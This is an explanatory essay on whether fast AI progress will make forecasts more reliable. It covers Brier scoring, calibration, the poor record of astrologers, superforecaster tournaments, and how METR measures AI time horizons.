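# Does accelerating AI progress mean that forecasts of the future will become more reliable?

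## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

Forecasting means stating in advance what will happen, or how likely it is to happen. Meteorologists forecast rain, banks forecast interest rates and intelligence agencies forecast coups. For most questions about politics, business and war, people have made forecasts by weighing the evidence and using their judgement. In the past few years, researchers and companies have also begun to put such questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

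Researchers often judge these systems by comparing them with superforecasters, people whose record in forecasting tournaments places them among the most accurate few per cent. Entrants in a tournament give probabilities for events over the coming months or years, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pioneered these contests and introduced the term, which spread with *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner.

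### Four premises

AI is improving exponentially, the argument runs, so forecasts of the future will soon be far more reliable than those of human experts, let alone those of astrologers and oracles. In that short form it skips most of its steps. In full it has four premises:

1. AI capability is growing exponentially or faster.
2. That growth carries over to forecasting skill.
3. Enough of the future is predictable for more skill to yield much more reliable forecasts.
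4. The world does not become harder to predict at the same pace.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Growth is exponential when a quantity doubles over equal stretches of time. Premise 1 concerns AI models in general, including their ability to write software or prove theorems. A model could get better at writing software every few months but improve slowly or not at all at forecasting elections, so premise 2, which says that general progress carries over to forecasting, needs its own evidence. Premise 3 concerns how predictable the world is. Nobody can expect to call the toss of a fair coin correctly more than 50% of the time, and if wars and recessions are partly random in the same way, extra skill eventually stops improving forecasts. Premise 4 accounts for the possibility that the future becomes harder to forecast. If new technology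 keeps producing events without precedent, forecasters could become more skilled every year without their forecasts becoming more accurate.

The blogger Scott Alexander put forward one version of the argument in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems were gaining about 0.9 points a month on a rating scale kept by Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Alexander argued that this trend would put them well beyond the best human forecasters by mid-2027. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), published in November, Alexander goes further and claims that AI already equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. However, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, still put human professionals ahead, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

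Ross Andersen had made a similar case in The Atlantic in February 2026, in *AI Is Getting Scary Good at Making Predictions*. AI had already outpredicted people in the closed world of board games, Andersen wrote, and might soon be better at "divining the future of our entire messy, contingent world". Gardner, Tetlock's co-author, discussed the article the same week in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, and imagined everyone on the planet getting top-tier forecasts on almost any question at almost no cost. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reversed a view de Neufville had held only a year before. De Neufville now thinks the systems still have some room to improve, because several of their faults, such as being unable to read some web pages, look easy to fix.

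Not long ago, people disagreed widely about how soon all this would happen. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

Neither Alexander nor Gardner fully defends the four premises. Gardner thinks complexity limits how far ahead anyone can see, doubts that AI can foresee rare shocks, and points out that a forecast everybody acts on can change the event it describes. Alexander trusts AI forecasts about elections and wars within the next year, but has much less trust in forecasts about slow, society-wide or very strange developments. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, which Alexander's own movement is working for,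 at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander set these figures aside because the question was probably outside what such systems forecast well, and admitted that doing so looked bad.

The main doubt comes from computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that much of the error in these forecasts is unavoidable and that human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. If they are right, the argument fails at premise 3 however fast the models improve. Alexander disagrees with them on most things but reports finding no decisive refutation of this prediction.

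### What makes a forecast reliable

To judge a forecast, people need a question that names an event, a date and a record that will settle the outcome. Scott Alexander gives an example on Astral Codex Ten. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he wanted to know its chances. "Will it succeed?" is too vague to score, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. An AI forecaster sold by the company FutureSearch answered 7%. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. Even the more specific question doesn't settle whether halving refers to the number of colds or to the number of people who catch one in a given year. The AI's answer also mentioned that the United States has no routine count of colds across the population, so a real halving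 might be hard to demonstrate.

The answer should be a probability forecast, a statement of how likely the event is. "Probably not" could mean 40% or 4%, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to fund the project. But a single probability is hard to check. If colds do halve by 2040, that doesn't prove that the forecaster who said 7% was wrong, since things with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. The WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide to testing forecasts, therefore describes how to judge a set of probabilities together.

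### The Brier score

Checking a set calls for a score. The one most forecasting research relies on goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to write down anything other than what they believed. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, as in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

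Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

For example, a forecaster gives a 90% chance to a government surviving the year, 70% to a central bank cutting interest rates by June, and 20% to a ceasefire by autumn. The government survives, the bank does not cut, and there is no ceasefire. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecasts are off by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The squares of these errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average, 0.18, is the Brier score. Forecasting 50% each time would have given a worse score of 0.25. Nearly all of the 0.18 comes from the interest-rate forecast, because squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones.

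Now suppose the same forecaster had rounded every forecast to certainty, giving 100%, 100% and 0%. The score would be (0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. Both sets of forecasts leaned the right way on two questions out of three, but the rounded set scores worse because it expresses more confidence than the forecaster had grounds for.

Forecasters also get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other number gives a higher, and therefore worse, expected score, such as 0.30 for reporting 100% or 0.25 for reporting 50%. Brier's own formula added the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores ran from 0 to 2 and were twice as large as these.

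Some publishers reverse the scale so that higher is better. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 100 to an infallible oracle and 50 to someone who always says 50%. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a person would get this score by giving 68.9% to every event on a list that then happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. Each forecast differs from the outcome by 0.311, so the equivalent Brier score is about 0.097, far from both the 0.25 of someone who always says 50% and the 0 of an oracle.

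### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. For example, three people could each forecast the chance of rain every morning for 100 days, with rain on 30 of them.

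| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Discriminating? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | Yes | No | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on each of the 30 wet days, 70% on each of the 70 dry days | No | Perfectly | 0.35 |
| Carla | 90% on 20 days (18 of them wet), 15% on 80 days (12 of them wet) | Yes | Partly | 0.12 |

Anna always gives the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on Tuesday. Ben's forecasts are badly calibrated, since it never rains on the days he puts at 70%, and he scores worse than someone who says 50% every day. But he separates wet days from dry ones without error, so anyone who spots the pattern can read his 90% as "rain" and his 70% as "dry" and have perfect forecasts. The WMO guide makes the general point that a biased forecast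 may still sort events well, in which case recalibrating it may improve it. Recalibration can't make Anna's forecasts more useful, because she gives the same number every day.

Brier recognized this in 1950. He gave an example in which ten real rain forecasts, from a period when it rained three times, scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. He also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. To judge that, one has to know how often the forecaster moved towards 0% or 100%, as Carla does and Anna never does.

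Meteorologists call the improvement over a simple reference forecast "skill". With the base rate as the reference, Carla's skill is 1 − 0.12/0.21, or about 0.43, which means her error is about 43% lower than Anna's. Meteorologists also use "reliability" to mean calibration alone, but the argument about AI uses "reliable" in the everyday sense, and in that sense Anna is not a reliable forecaster. Much more reliable forecasts would have to discriminate better, which requires knowing what distinguishes one case from another.

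### Why "right 85% of the time" means nothing on its own

Journalists and companies often describe a forecaster by a percentage of correct calls, which shows little about skill unless it is compared with what a person could score by making the same forecast every time. The WMO guide gives an invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts in which 304 out of 365, or 83%, were correct. It rained on only 105 of those days, so a person who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. In the Sahara in the dry season, the same forecast would be right almost always, and 83% would be a very poor score. Astral Codex Ten gives the extreme case of predicting the sunrise, where even a perfect record is no evidence of skill.

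Rare events make this problem worse. The meteorologist Allan Murphy has written the history of a famous example, in which Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published experimental tornado forecasts in 1884. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* shows that correct calls of "no tornado" dominate the results because tornadoes are so uncommon. A forecaster can make many such calls without knowing anything about tornadoes. Finley's improvement in accuracy over random chance was 36%, which is real skill but much less than a raw count of correct calls would suggest. The Brier score has the same weakness. If an event happens one time in a hundred, a forecaster who always says 1% will score about 0.01 without showing any skill.

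Questions about human affairs vary just as widely in difficulty. Harford contrasts "Will Scotland declare independence from the UK by the end of October?", which hardly anyone would get wrong, with whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. A forecaster's average score on many questions like the first is weak evidence of how well they would do on questions like the second. The cleanest way to compare forecasters is to score them on the same questions.

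One of the competitors can come from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The trading price can be read as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 should Smith win the election trades at 11 cents, the price implies that Smith has roughly an 11% chance. The large prediction markets are Kalshi and Polymarket. A price is only as good as the contract's wording, and Astral Codex Ten warns that some traders profit from rules that depart from the common-sense meaning of the question. Alexander still expects markets to keep a role in judging which AI to believe, because the most credible one will be the one that consistently wins money from the others.

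For a fair comparison, forecasters also have to answer at the same time, because difficulty depends on lead time, or how far ahead a forecast is made. The winner of an election may be hard to predict two years out and close to obvious on the eve of the vote. A system that answers late will therefore tend to look better than one that answers early, even if it is no better at forecasting politics. For AI to make forecasts "much more reliable", its Brier scores would have to fall well below those of superforecasters and markets on the same questions at the same lead time.

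## What divination and human judgement achieve

Whether AI can forecast far better than diviners and human experts depends partly on how well they already do. Under controlled conditions, diviners have done about as well as guessing, so AI would only need to do slightly better than that to beat them. Human forecasters range from political experts who barely beat chance to teams of superforecasters who are much more accurate.

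### What a diviner takes in and puts out

An astrologer starts from the date, time and place of a person's birth. According to *Astrology* (Carlson, 1988), these determine the natal chart, which shows where the sun, moon and planets were among the twelve signs of the zodiac and twelve sectors of the sky called houses. The astrologer uses the chart and the angles between the planets to describe the client's character and destiny. Astrologers disagree about most of these steps. They use two zodiacs, which generally lead to contradictory conclusions about the same client, and at least three systems of houses, two of which don't work for people born above a latitude of 66.5 degrees.

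Other methods use chance more openly. *Meaningfulness in the I Ching Using a Q-Sort RNG Method* (Storm, 2025) describes how a user of the I Ching, an ancient Chinese system, throws three coins six times to pick one of 64 figures called hexagrams, each with its own reading. A tarot reader lays out cards from a shuffled deck and interprets them in light of the client's question. Oracles answered questions, sometimes in words that would fit any outcome. In the most famous story, the oracle at Delphi told King Croesus that he would destroy a great empire if he went to war, and he went to war and lost his own empire.

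Researchers have tested astrologers far more often than other diviners. The Skeptic's *A look at the world of Tarot cards* reports that its writer knew of no properly conducted tarot trial that stood up to examination.

### Matching people to charts

Most tests of astrology check whether astrologers can learn anything about a person from a natal chart, not whether they can predict that person's future. If a chart doesn't help them describe the person, there is little reason to expect it to help them predict what will happen to that person.

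The physicist Shawn Carlson ran the best-known test of astrology, which Nature published in 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983) describes the design. Volunteers supplied their birth details and took the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire with 480 true-or-false items that scores people on 18 traits. Astrologers then received each volunteer's natal chart with three personality profiles, one belonging to that volunteer and two to other volunteers chosen at random. Neither the astrologers nor Carlson knew which was which. Guessing would find the right profile a third of the time, and the astrologers who advised on the design predicted that they would be right at least half the time. Over 116 charts, the astrologers chose correctly 34% of the time, and they were no more accurate when they rated a profile as a close fit.

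Carlson also asked volunteers to pick their own astrological description from three. They couldn't, but they couldn't pick out their own questionnaire profile either, so he drew no conclusion from this part of the study. *Science versus the stars* (2008) describes a test that largely avoided this problem. Fifty-two students each saw one true and one bogus summary of their personality. They recognised their results from a different personality questionnaire more often than expected by chance, but not their astrological descriptions.

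The psychologist Suitbert Ertel disputes Carlson's verdict in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009). He objects that random profiles can be too alike to tell apart, and that Carlson should have counted first and second choices together. The astrologers ranked the right profile first 40 times, second 46 times and third 28 times. That makes 86 first and second choices, where guessing would give about 77, and guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. The second objection has some force, because Carlson had planned to look at the combined choices before he saw the data. But nearly all of the excess comes from second choices, and Ertel considers the results too weak to verify astrology. They are also far weaker than the astrologers had expected.

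*Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (Greenberg and Ferretti, 2024) reports a larger test by Clearer Thinking, a website that had already tested sun signs and had heard from astrologers that real astrology uses the whole chart. Six astrologers helped design the new test. For each of 12 real people, participants read 50 pieces of information, including a short life story, and chose the person's natal chart from five. The 152 astrologers averaged 2.49 correct answers, against 2.4 for guessing, and none got more than five right. The five who called themselves world-class experts thought they had got 10.2 right on average, but they averaged 2.2.

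Greenberg and Ferretti's astrologers all judged the same 12 people, which can be a weakness. Carlson's 1988 review criticises a test from around 1960 for this reason. Thirty astrologers had looked at the same ten pairs of charts, so if they shared a rule that happened to fit those charts, they would all have scored well by luck. This was unlikely with Greenberg and Ferretti's astrologers because they hardly agreed. Two of the most experienced picked the same chart 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

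Astrologers have also performed at about chance level in tests of simpler judgements. *The Astrotest* reports that when the researcher Geoffrey Dean gave 45 astrologers the charts of 60 strong introverts and 60 strong extraverts, their judgements were correct 50.2% of the time. *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?* (Dean and Kelly, 2003) pooled more than forty controlled studies and found that astrologers did not perform significantly better than chance.

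Clients' belief that their readings are accurate is poor evidence against these results. Dean gave 22 people readings that were the opposite of what their charts implied. According to the Astronomical Society of the Pacific's *The Universe at Your Fingertips*, 95% of them said the readings applied to them, the same share as among people whose readings matched their charts.

### Predicting events

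Researchers have tested astrologers' predictions less often and less rigorously. The astronomers Roger Culver and Philip Ianna checked 3,011 specific predictions that astrologers made over five years, many of them about politicians and film stars. About 90% were false. Kurtz and Fraknoi (1989) report in *Belief in the Stars is not a Good Sign* that a sample of college students did slightly better by guessing, but they do not say whether the students guessed about the same events.

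*The Great Australian Psychic Prediction Project* (Saunders, 2021) used a larger collection of more than 3,800 predictions, which 207 psychics and astrologers published in Australia between 2000 and 2020. Volunteers marked 11% as correct, 53% as wrong and 19% as too vague to judge. They put another 15% in a separate class for events that anyone would have expected, such as earthquakes in Japan. Those predictions also came true, which brings the total to about 26%. According to the headline, the psychics did worse than chance, but 11% is the wrong figure for that comparison because it excludes the easiest predictions. One psychic correctly predicted terrorist attacks on major American cities in 2001, but fewer than 5% of her 213 predictions in the collection were correct.

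Earthquakes are a fairer test, because past records show how often a vague prediction would come true by luck. *Prediction monitoring and evaluation program* (Hunter and Derr, 1978) describes how the US Geological Survey began scoring earthquake predictions and soon had over 2,500 from more than 230 people. Kurtz and Fraknoi report that Survey staff analysed 240 predictions by 27 astrologers and found them no more accurate than chance. Astrologers have also missed larger events, such as the First World War. Big Think recounts that the magazine *Modern Astrology* predicted a year of peace at the start of 1914.

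### Why an unrelated method cannot beat the base rate

Nobody needs to test every form of divination separately. If a method's output has no connection with the event, a little algebra shows the best score it can get. Suppose an event happens with frequency p and a diviner gives it probabilities f that are statistically independent of whether it happens. Then:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (average f − p)² + variance of f

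The first term is the score of someone who always states the base rate. The other two terms can't be negative, so the diviner can't beat that score. To equal it, the diviner has to give the base rate every time, so the coins or cards can't affect the forecast.

In the earlier example, it rains on 30 days out of 100, and Anna, who said 30% every day, scored 0.21. A diviner who tosses a coin each morning and says 90% for heads and 10% for tails can expect a score of 0.41 (0.21 + 0.04 + 0.16). Recalibration would replace both numbers with 30%, which would lower the score to 0.21 but no further.

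A diviner may still beat the base rate by applying ordinary human judgement to other information. Dean found that astrologers could tell extreme personalities apart when they could pick up clues from his body language, but not when he removed the clues. An astrologer who reads the newspapers may also make decent political forecasts.

### What else divination might be for

In *De Divinatione*, a dialogue from 44 BC, Cicero has his brother Quintus defend divination. Quintus argues that people can know from long experience that a sign works without knowing why, as they do with medicinal herbs, and that a few failures no more discredit diviners than they discredit doctors. Cicero replies in his own voice that diviners have no subject of their own, because people already consult doctors about illness and pilots about sailing, and nobody can foresee an event that really happens by chance. He also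 recalls that astrologers had promised Pompey, Crassus and Caesar that each would die old, at home and in glory, but all three died violently. Cicero was himself an augur, a priest who read signs from the gods, and he still wanted Rome to keep the practice for the sake of public order and tradition.

The social scientist Omar Khayyam Moore proposed in 1957 that divination could have a practical benefit. When Naskapi hunters in Labrador were short of food and unsure where to find caribou, they held an animal's shoulder blade over hot coals and chose their direction from the cracks and burns. Moore suggested that this worked as a crude randomiser, which could help even if the bone held no information about where the caribou were. Hunters who keep returning to places where they have succeeded may teach the animals to avoid those places, so an arbitrary choice could do better than a reasoned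 one.

Critics, including Vollweiler and Sanchez in a 1983 article, questioned whether the ethnographic evidence supports Moore's theory. A hunter has to interpret the cracks, so his own hunches can still influence his choice, and a bone that cracks in similar ways each time is not a good randomiser. Moore also had no evidence that hunters who followed the bone caught more than those who didn't. Even if he was right, the bone helped hunters by making them unpredictable to prey, without predicting where the prey would be.

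Some astrologers have also given up the claim that the planets carry information. According to Dean and Kelly, Geoffrey Cornelius treats the chart as closer to a ritual, in which the reading depends on the astrologer's state of mind. Charles Harvey, a fellow astrologer, pointed out that this view leaves no way to make astrology better than reading tea leaves.

The sociologist Elena Esposito compares divination with machine learning in *Artificial Communication* (2022). Statisticians traditionally describe groups and averages, whereas diviners and predictive algorithms both offer answers about a particular person. Neither needs to explain the causes, and people may help make the answer come true by acting on it. The comparison is useful for understanding how people use predictions, but it doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. An algorithm's inputs can be related to the outcome, and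 anyone can check its accuracy by scoring its forecasts.

### Political experts

Human judgement does have access to relevant information, but for a long time hardly anyone measured how well experts used it. Philip Tetlock spent about two decades doing so and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from them. They typically assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

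On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each of the three outcomes the same probability. They beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but specialists were hardly better in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the recent rate of change would continue, were more accurate than nearly all the experts.

The average combines two kinds of expert who performed differently. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, from foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. The foxes were better calibrated and beat chance by a modest margin, while the hedgehogs did worse than chance, especially on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. The hedgehogs also tended to be more famous.

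### Simple rules against experts

The success of crude rules in Tetlock's study fits a much older finding. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed around twenty comparisons between clinicians and simple formulas at tasks such as predicting which prisoners would reoffend or which students would get good grades. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such studies. The formulas did clearly better in 64, the experts did clearly better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the rest.

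Consistency explains much of this. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a formula fitted to clinicians' own past judgements usually predicted better than the clinicians did, because it left out that variation.

Formulas can miss unusual facts that change the outcome. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A rule based on his habits will predict that he goes this week too, even if he has just broken his leg. A formula also needs many past cases with known outcomes. Those exist for parole decisions and bank loans, but not for whether two particular governments will sign a treaty by June.

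### Futurists

Futurists mostly make predictions that reach decades ahead, where there are no comparable past cases. Ray Kurzweil is the most relevant here because he relied on exponential trends. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. A blogger who graded the same list of predictions, from Wikipedia, got 7%. The blogger also graded other well-known futurists, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

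These percentages come from one person's reading, and the gap between 86% and 7% shows how much a score depends on the grader when predictions are loosely worded. They also can't be compared with the 11% for Australian psychics, since predicting a technology decades ahead is much harder than predicting a celebrity divorce. The same blogger gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan makes cautious bets against other people's bold claims.

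Kurzweil expected growth to accelerate in nearly every field, including some where the data showed no acceleration. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year per year. The actual gain was about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it was not accelerating. Exponential improvement in computers did not produce exponential gains in life expectancy. Premise 2 of the argument about AI involves a similar step, from growth in one thing to growth in another.

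### Superforecasters

The strongest evidence that some people forecast well comes from a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA asked around 500 questions about world affairs, most of them about events less than a year ahead. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

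According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, the Good Judgment Project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which the agency dropped the other teams. Three things helped. About an hour of training in topics such as base rates improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Volunteers who worked in teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. And after each year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together.

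About 70% of that top 2% kept their place the following year. Some of them must have been lucky, but nearly all would have dropped back if their results had been due only to luck. Working together also made them more accurate, and their teams beat the project's prediction markets by 15 to 30%.

The project also gained a lot from averaging. Francis Galton had noticed the effect in 1907, when the middle guess of 787 people at a country fair came within 1% of the weight of an ox. With Brier scores, the size of the gain follows from an exact rule:

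Brier score of the average forecast = average of the individual Brier scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The average forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. It can still score worse than the best forecaster, as it does here.

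The Good Judgment Project improved on plain averaging by giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the result towards 0% or 100%. The push makes sense because if several people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them.

### From chance to superforecaster teams

The evidence suggests this order of forecasting accuracy, from worst to best: diviners and others who guess, typical political experts, simple statistical rules, superforecasters, and superforecasters in teams. Researchers have compared only some neighbours in this ranking on the same questions.

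| Comparison | Result | Same questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Astrologers and random guessing, matching people to charts | No clear difference | Yes |
| Diviners and political experts | Nobody has measured it | No |
| Political experts and equal probabilities for every outcome | About level | Yes |
| Political experts and simple statistical rules | Rules ahead | Yes |
| Simple statistical rules and superforecasters | No direct test in either of Tetlock's projects | No |
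| Superforecasters and ordinary volunteers | Superforecasters ahead | Yes |
| Superforecaster teams and the project's prediction markets | Teams 15–30% ahead | Yes |

The least certain step is from statistical rules to superforecasters. Tetlock's experts often had to forecast several years ahead, while the tournament questions usually closed within months and were therefore easier. This explains some of the apparent gap between the experts and the superforecasters, but nobody knows how much.

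## What it means for AI capability to grow exponentially

The hope that AI will far outperform superforecasters starts from premise 1, that AI capability is growing exponentially or faster. In mathematics, "exponential" describes the shape of a curve, and the growth can be slow, although in everyday speech the word often means very fast. Money in a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years.

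### Five growth curves

Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount in every period, and exponential when it rises by the same factor. With a starting value a, a yearly increase b and a doubling time d, the value after t years is:

Linear: y = a + b × t

Exponential: y = a × 2^(t/d)

Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. A quantity that doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third grows in this way. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case:

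Hyperbolic: y = a / (1 − t/T)

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at time T. No real quantity can do that, which means that a hyperbolic trend has to break down before T. An S-shaped or logistic curve starts out almost exponential and then slows as it approaches a ceiling K:

S-shaped: y = K / (1 + (K/a − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

The table follows one example of each from a starting value of 1.

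| Growth | Formula used | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential | 1 × 2 × … × (t + 1) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 / (6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |
| S-shaped | 20 / (1 + 19 × 2^(−t)) | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |

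Early values don't reliably show which curve a quantity is following. The hyperbolic example has the lowest value of the five until year 4 and becomes infinite two years later. The S-shaped example nearly doubles in its first year, so someone with only a year or two of rough data could easily mistake it for an exponential.

"Exponential" and "accelerating" are also easy to confuse. The exponential quantity in the table accelerates in one sense, because it gains 1 in the first year and 32 in the sixth. But it doubles every year, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Researchers who ask whether AI progress is accelerating usually want to know whether its doubling time is getting shorter, which would make the line bend upwards. AI progress could be exponential without accelerating in this sense.

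### The answer depends on the unit

None of these formulas specifies what y is. For a savings account, y is money, but AI capability has no obvious unit, and the choice of unit can change the shape of the curve.

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on how it is measured. Progress has looked roughly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, but exponential on a chart by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Many of the same models appear in both measures.

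Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that linear growth in benchmark scores and exponential growth in time horizons are essentially the same trend measured on different scales. On METR's set of tasks, a model that solves about six percentage points more of the tasks has about twice the time horizon. If four successive models solve 40%, 46%, 52% and 58% of the tasks, their scores grow linearly while their time horizons about double with each model. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is a better account of how capable the models are.

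Lewis's larger claim is that capability has no natural scale. To say that something has doubled, we need a scale with equal steps and a true zero. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. Exam marks are even less suited to such comparisons. A student who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better. In Lewis's view, AI benchmarks are limited in the same way, since they can usually rank two models but can't measure the gap between them.

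Lewis argues that treating capability as proportional to time horizon has absurd results, even though time horizon is measured in hours, which have a true zero and are understood by everyone. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If hours measured capability directly, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

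He suggests that time horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs for a task multiplies as the task gets harder for them. An educated adult with the textbooks might need weeks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, AI models that improve at a steady pace will have exponentially growing time horizons.

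This is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of general intelligence. The exponential trend is still meaningful, because employers pay for work by the hour, and an AI model that can take on jobs twice as long may be worth much more to them. Whether AI capability is growing exponentially has no definite answer until someone names a unit, such as the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Forecasting accuracy is measured in a different unit, the Brier score, and a doubled time horizon doesn't imply a halved Brier score.

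### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the solution works. They take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day.

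METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The professionals are new to the code they work on, so METR compares a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

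AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR gives each model a scaffold, which is software that supplies it with tools and manages its steps. Each model normally attempts every task six times, and staff check the runs for cheating. The time the AI takes doesn't matter, though it is usually several times faster than a person when it succeeds.

The next step is to fit a curve to the results. Longer tasks are generally harder for AI models, so METR estimates how the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, goes up. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original version as:

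ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how quickly the odds fall each time a task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon, h, is:

h = 2^(α/β)

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's figure for 80% success was only 25 minutes. With t in minutes, those two points give an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.565. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

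These percentages are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, and doesn't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours.

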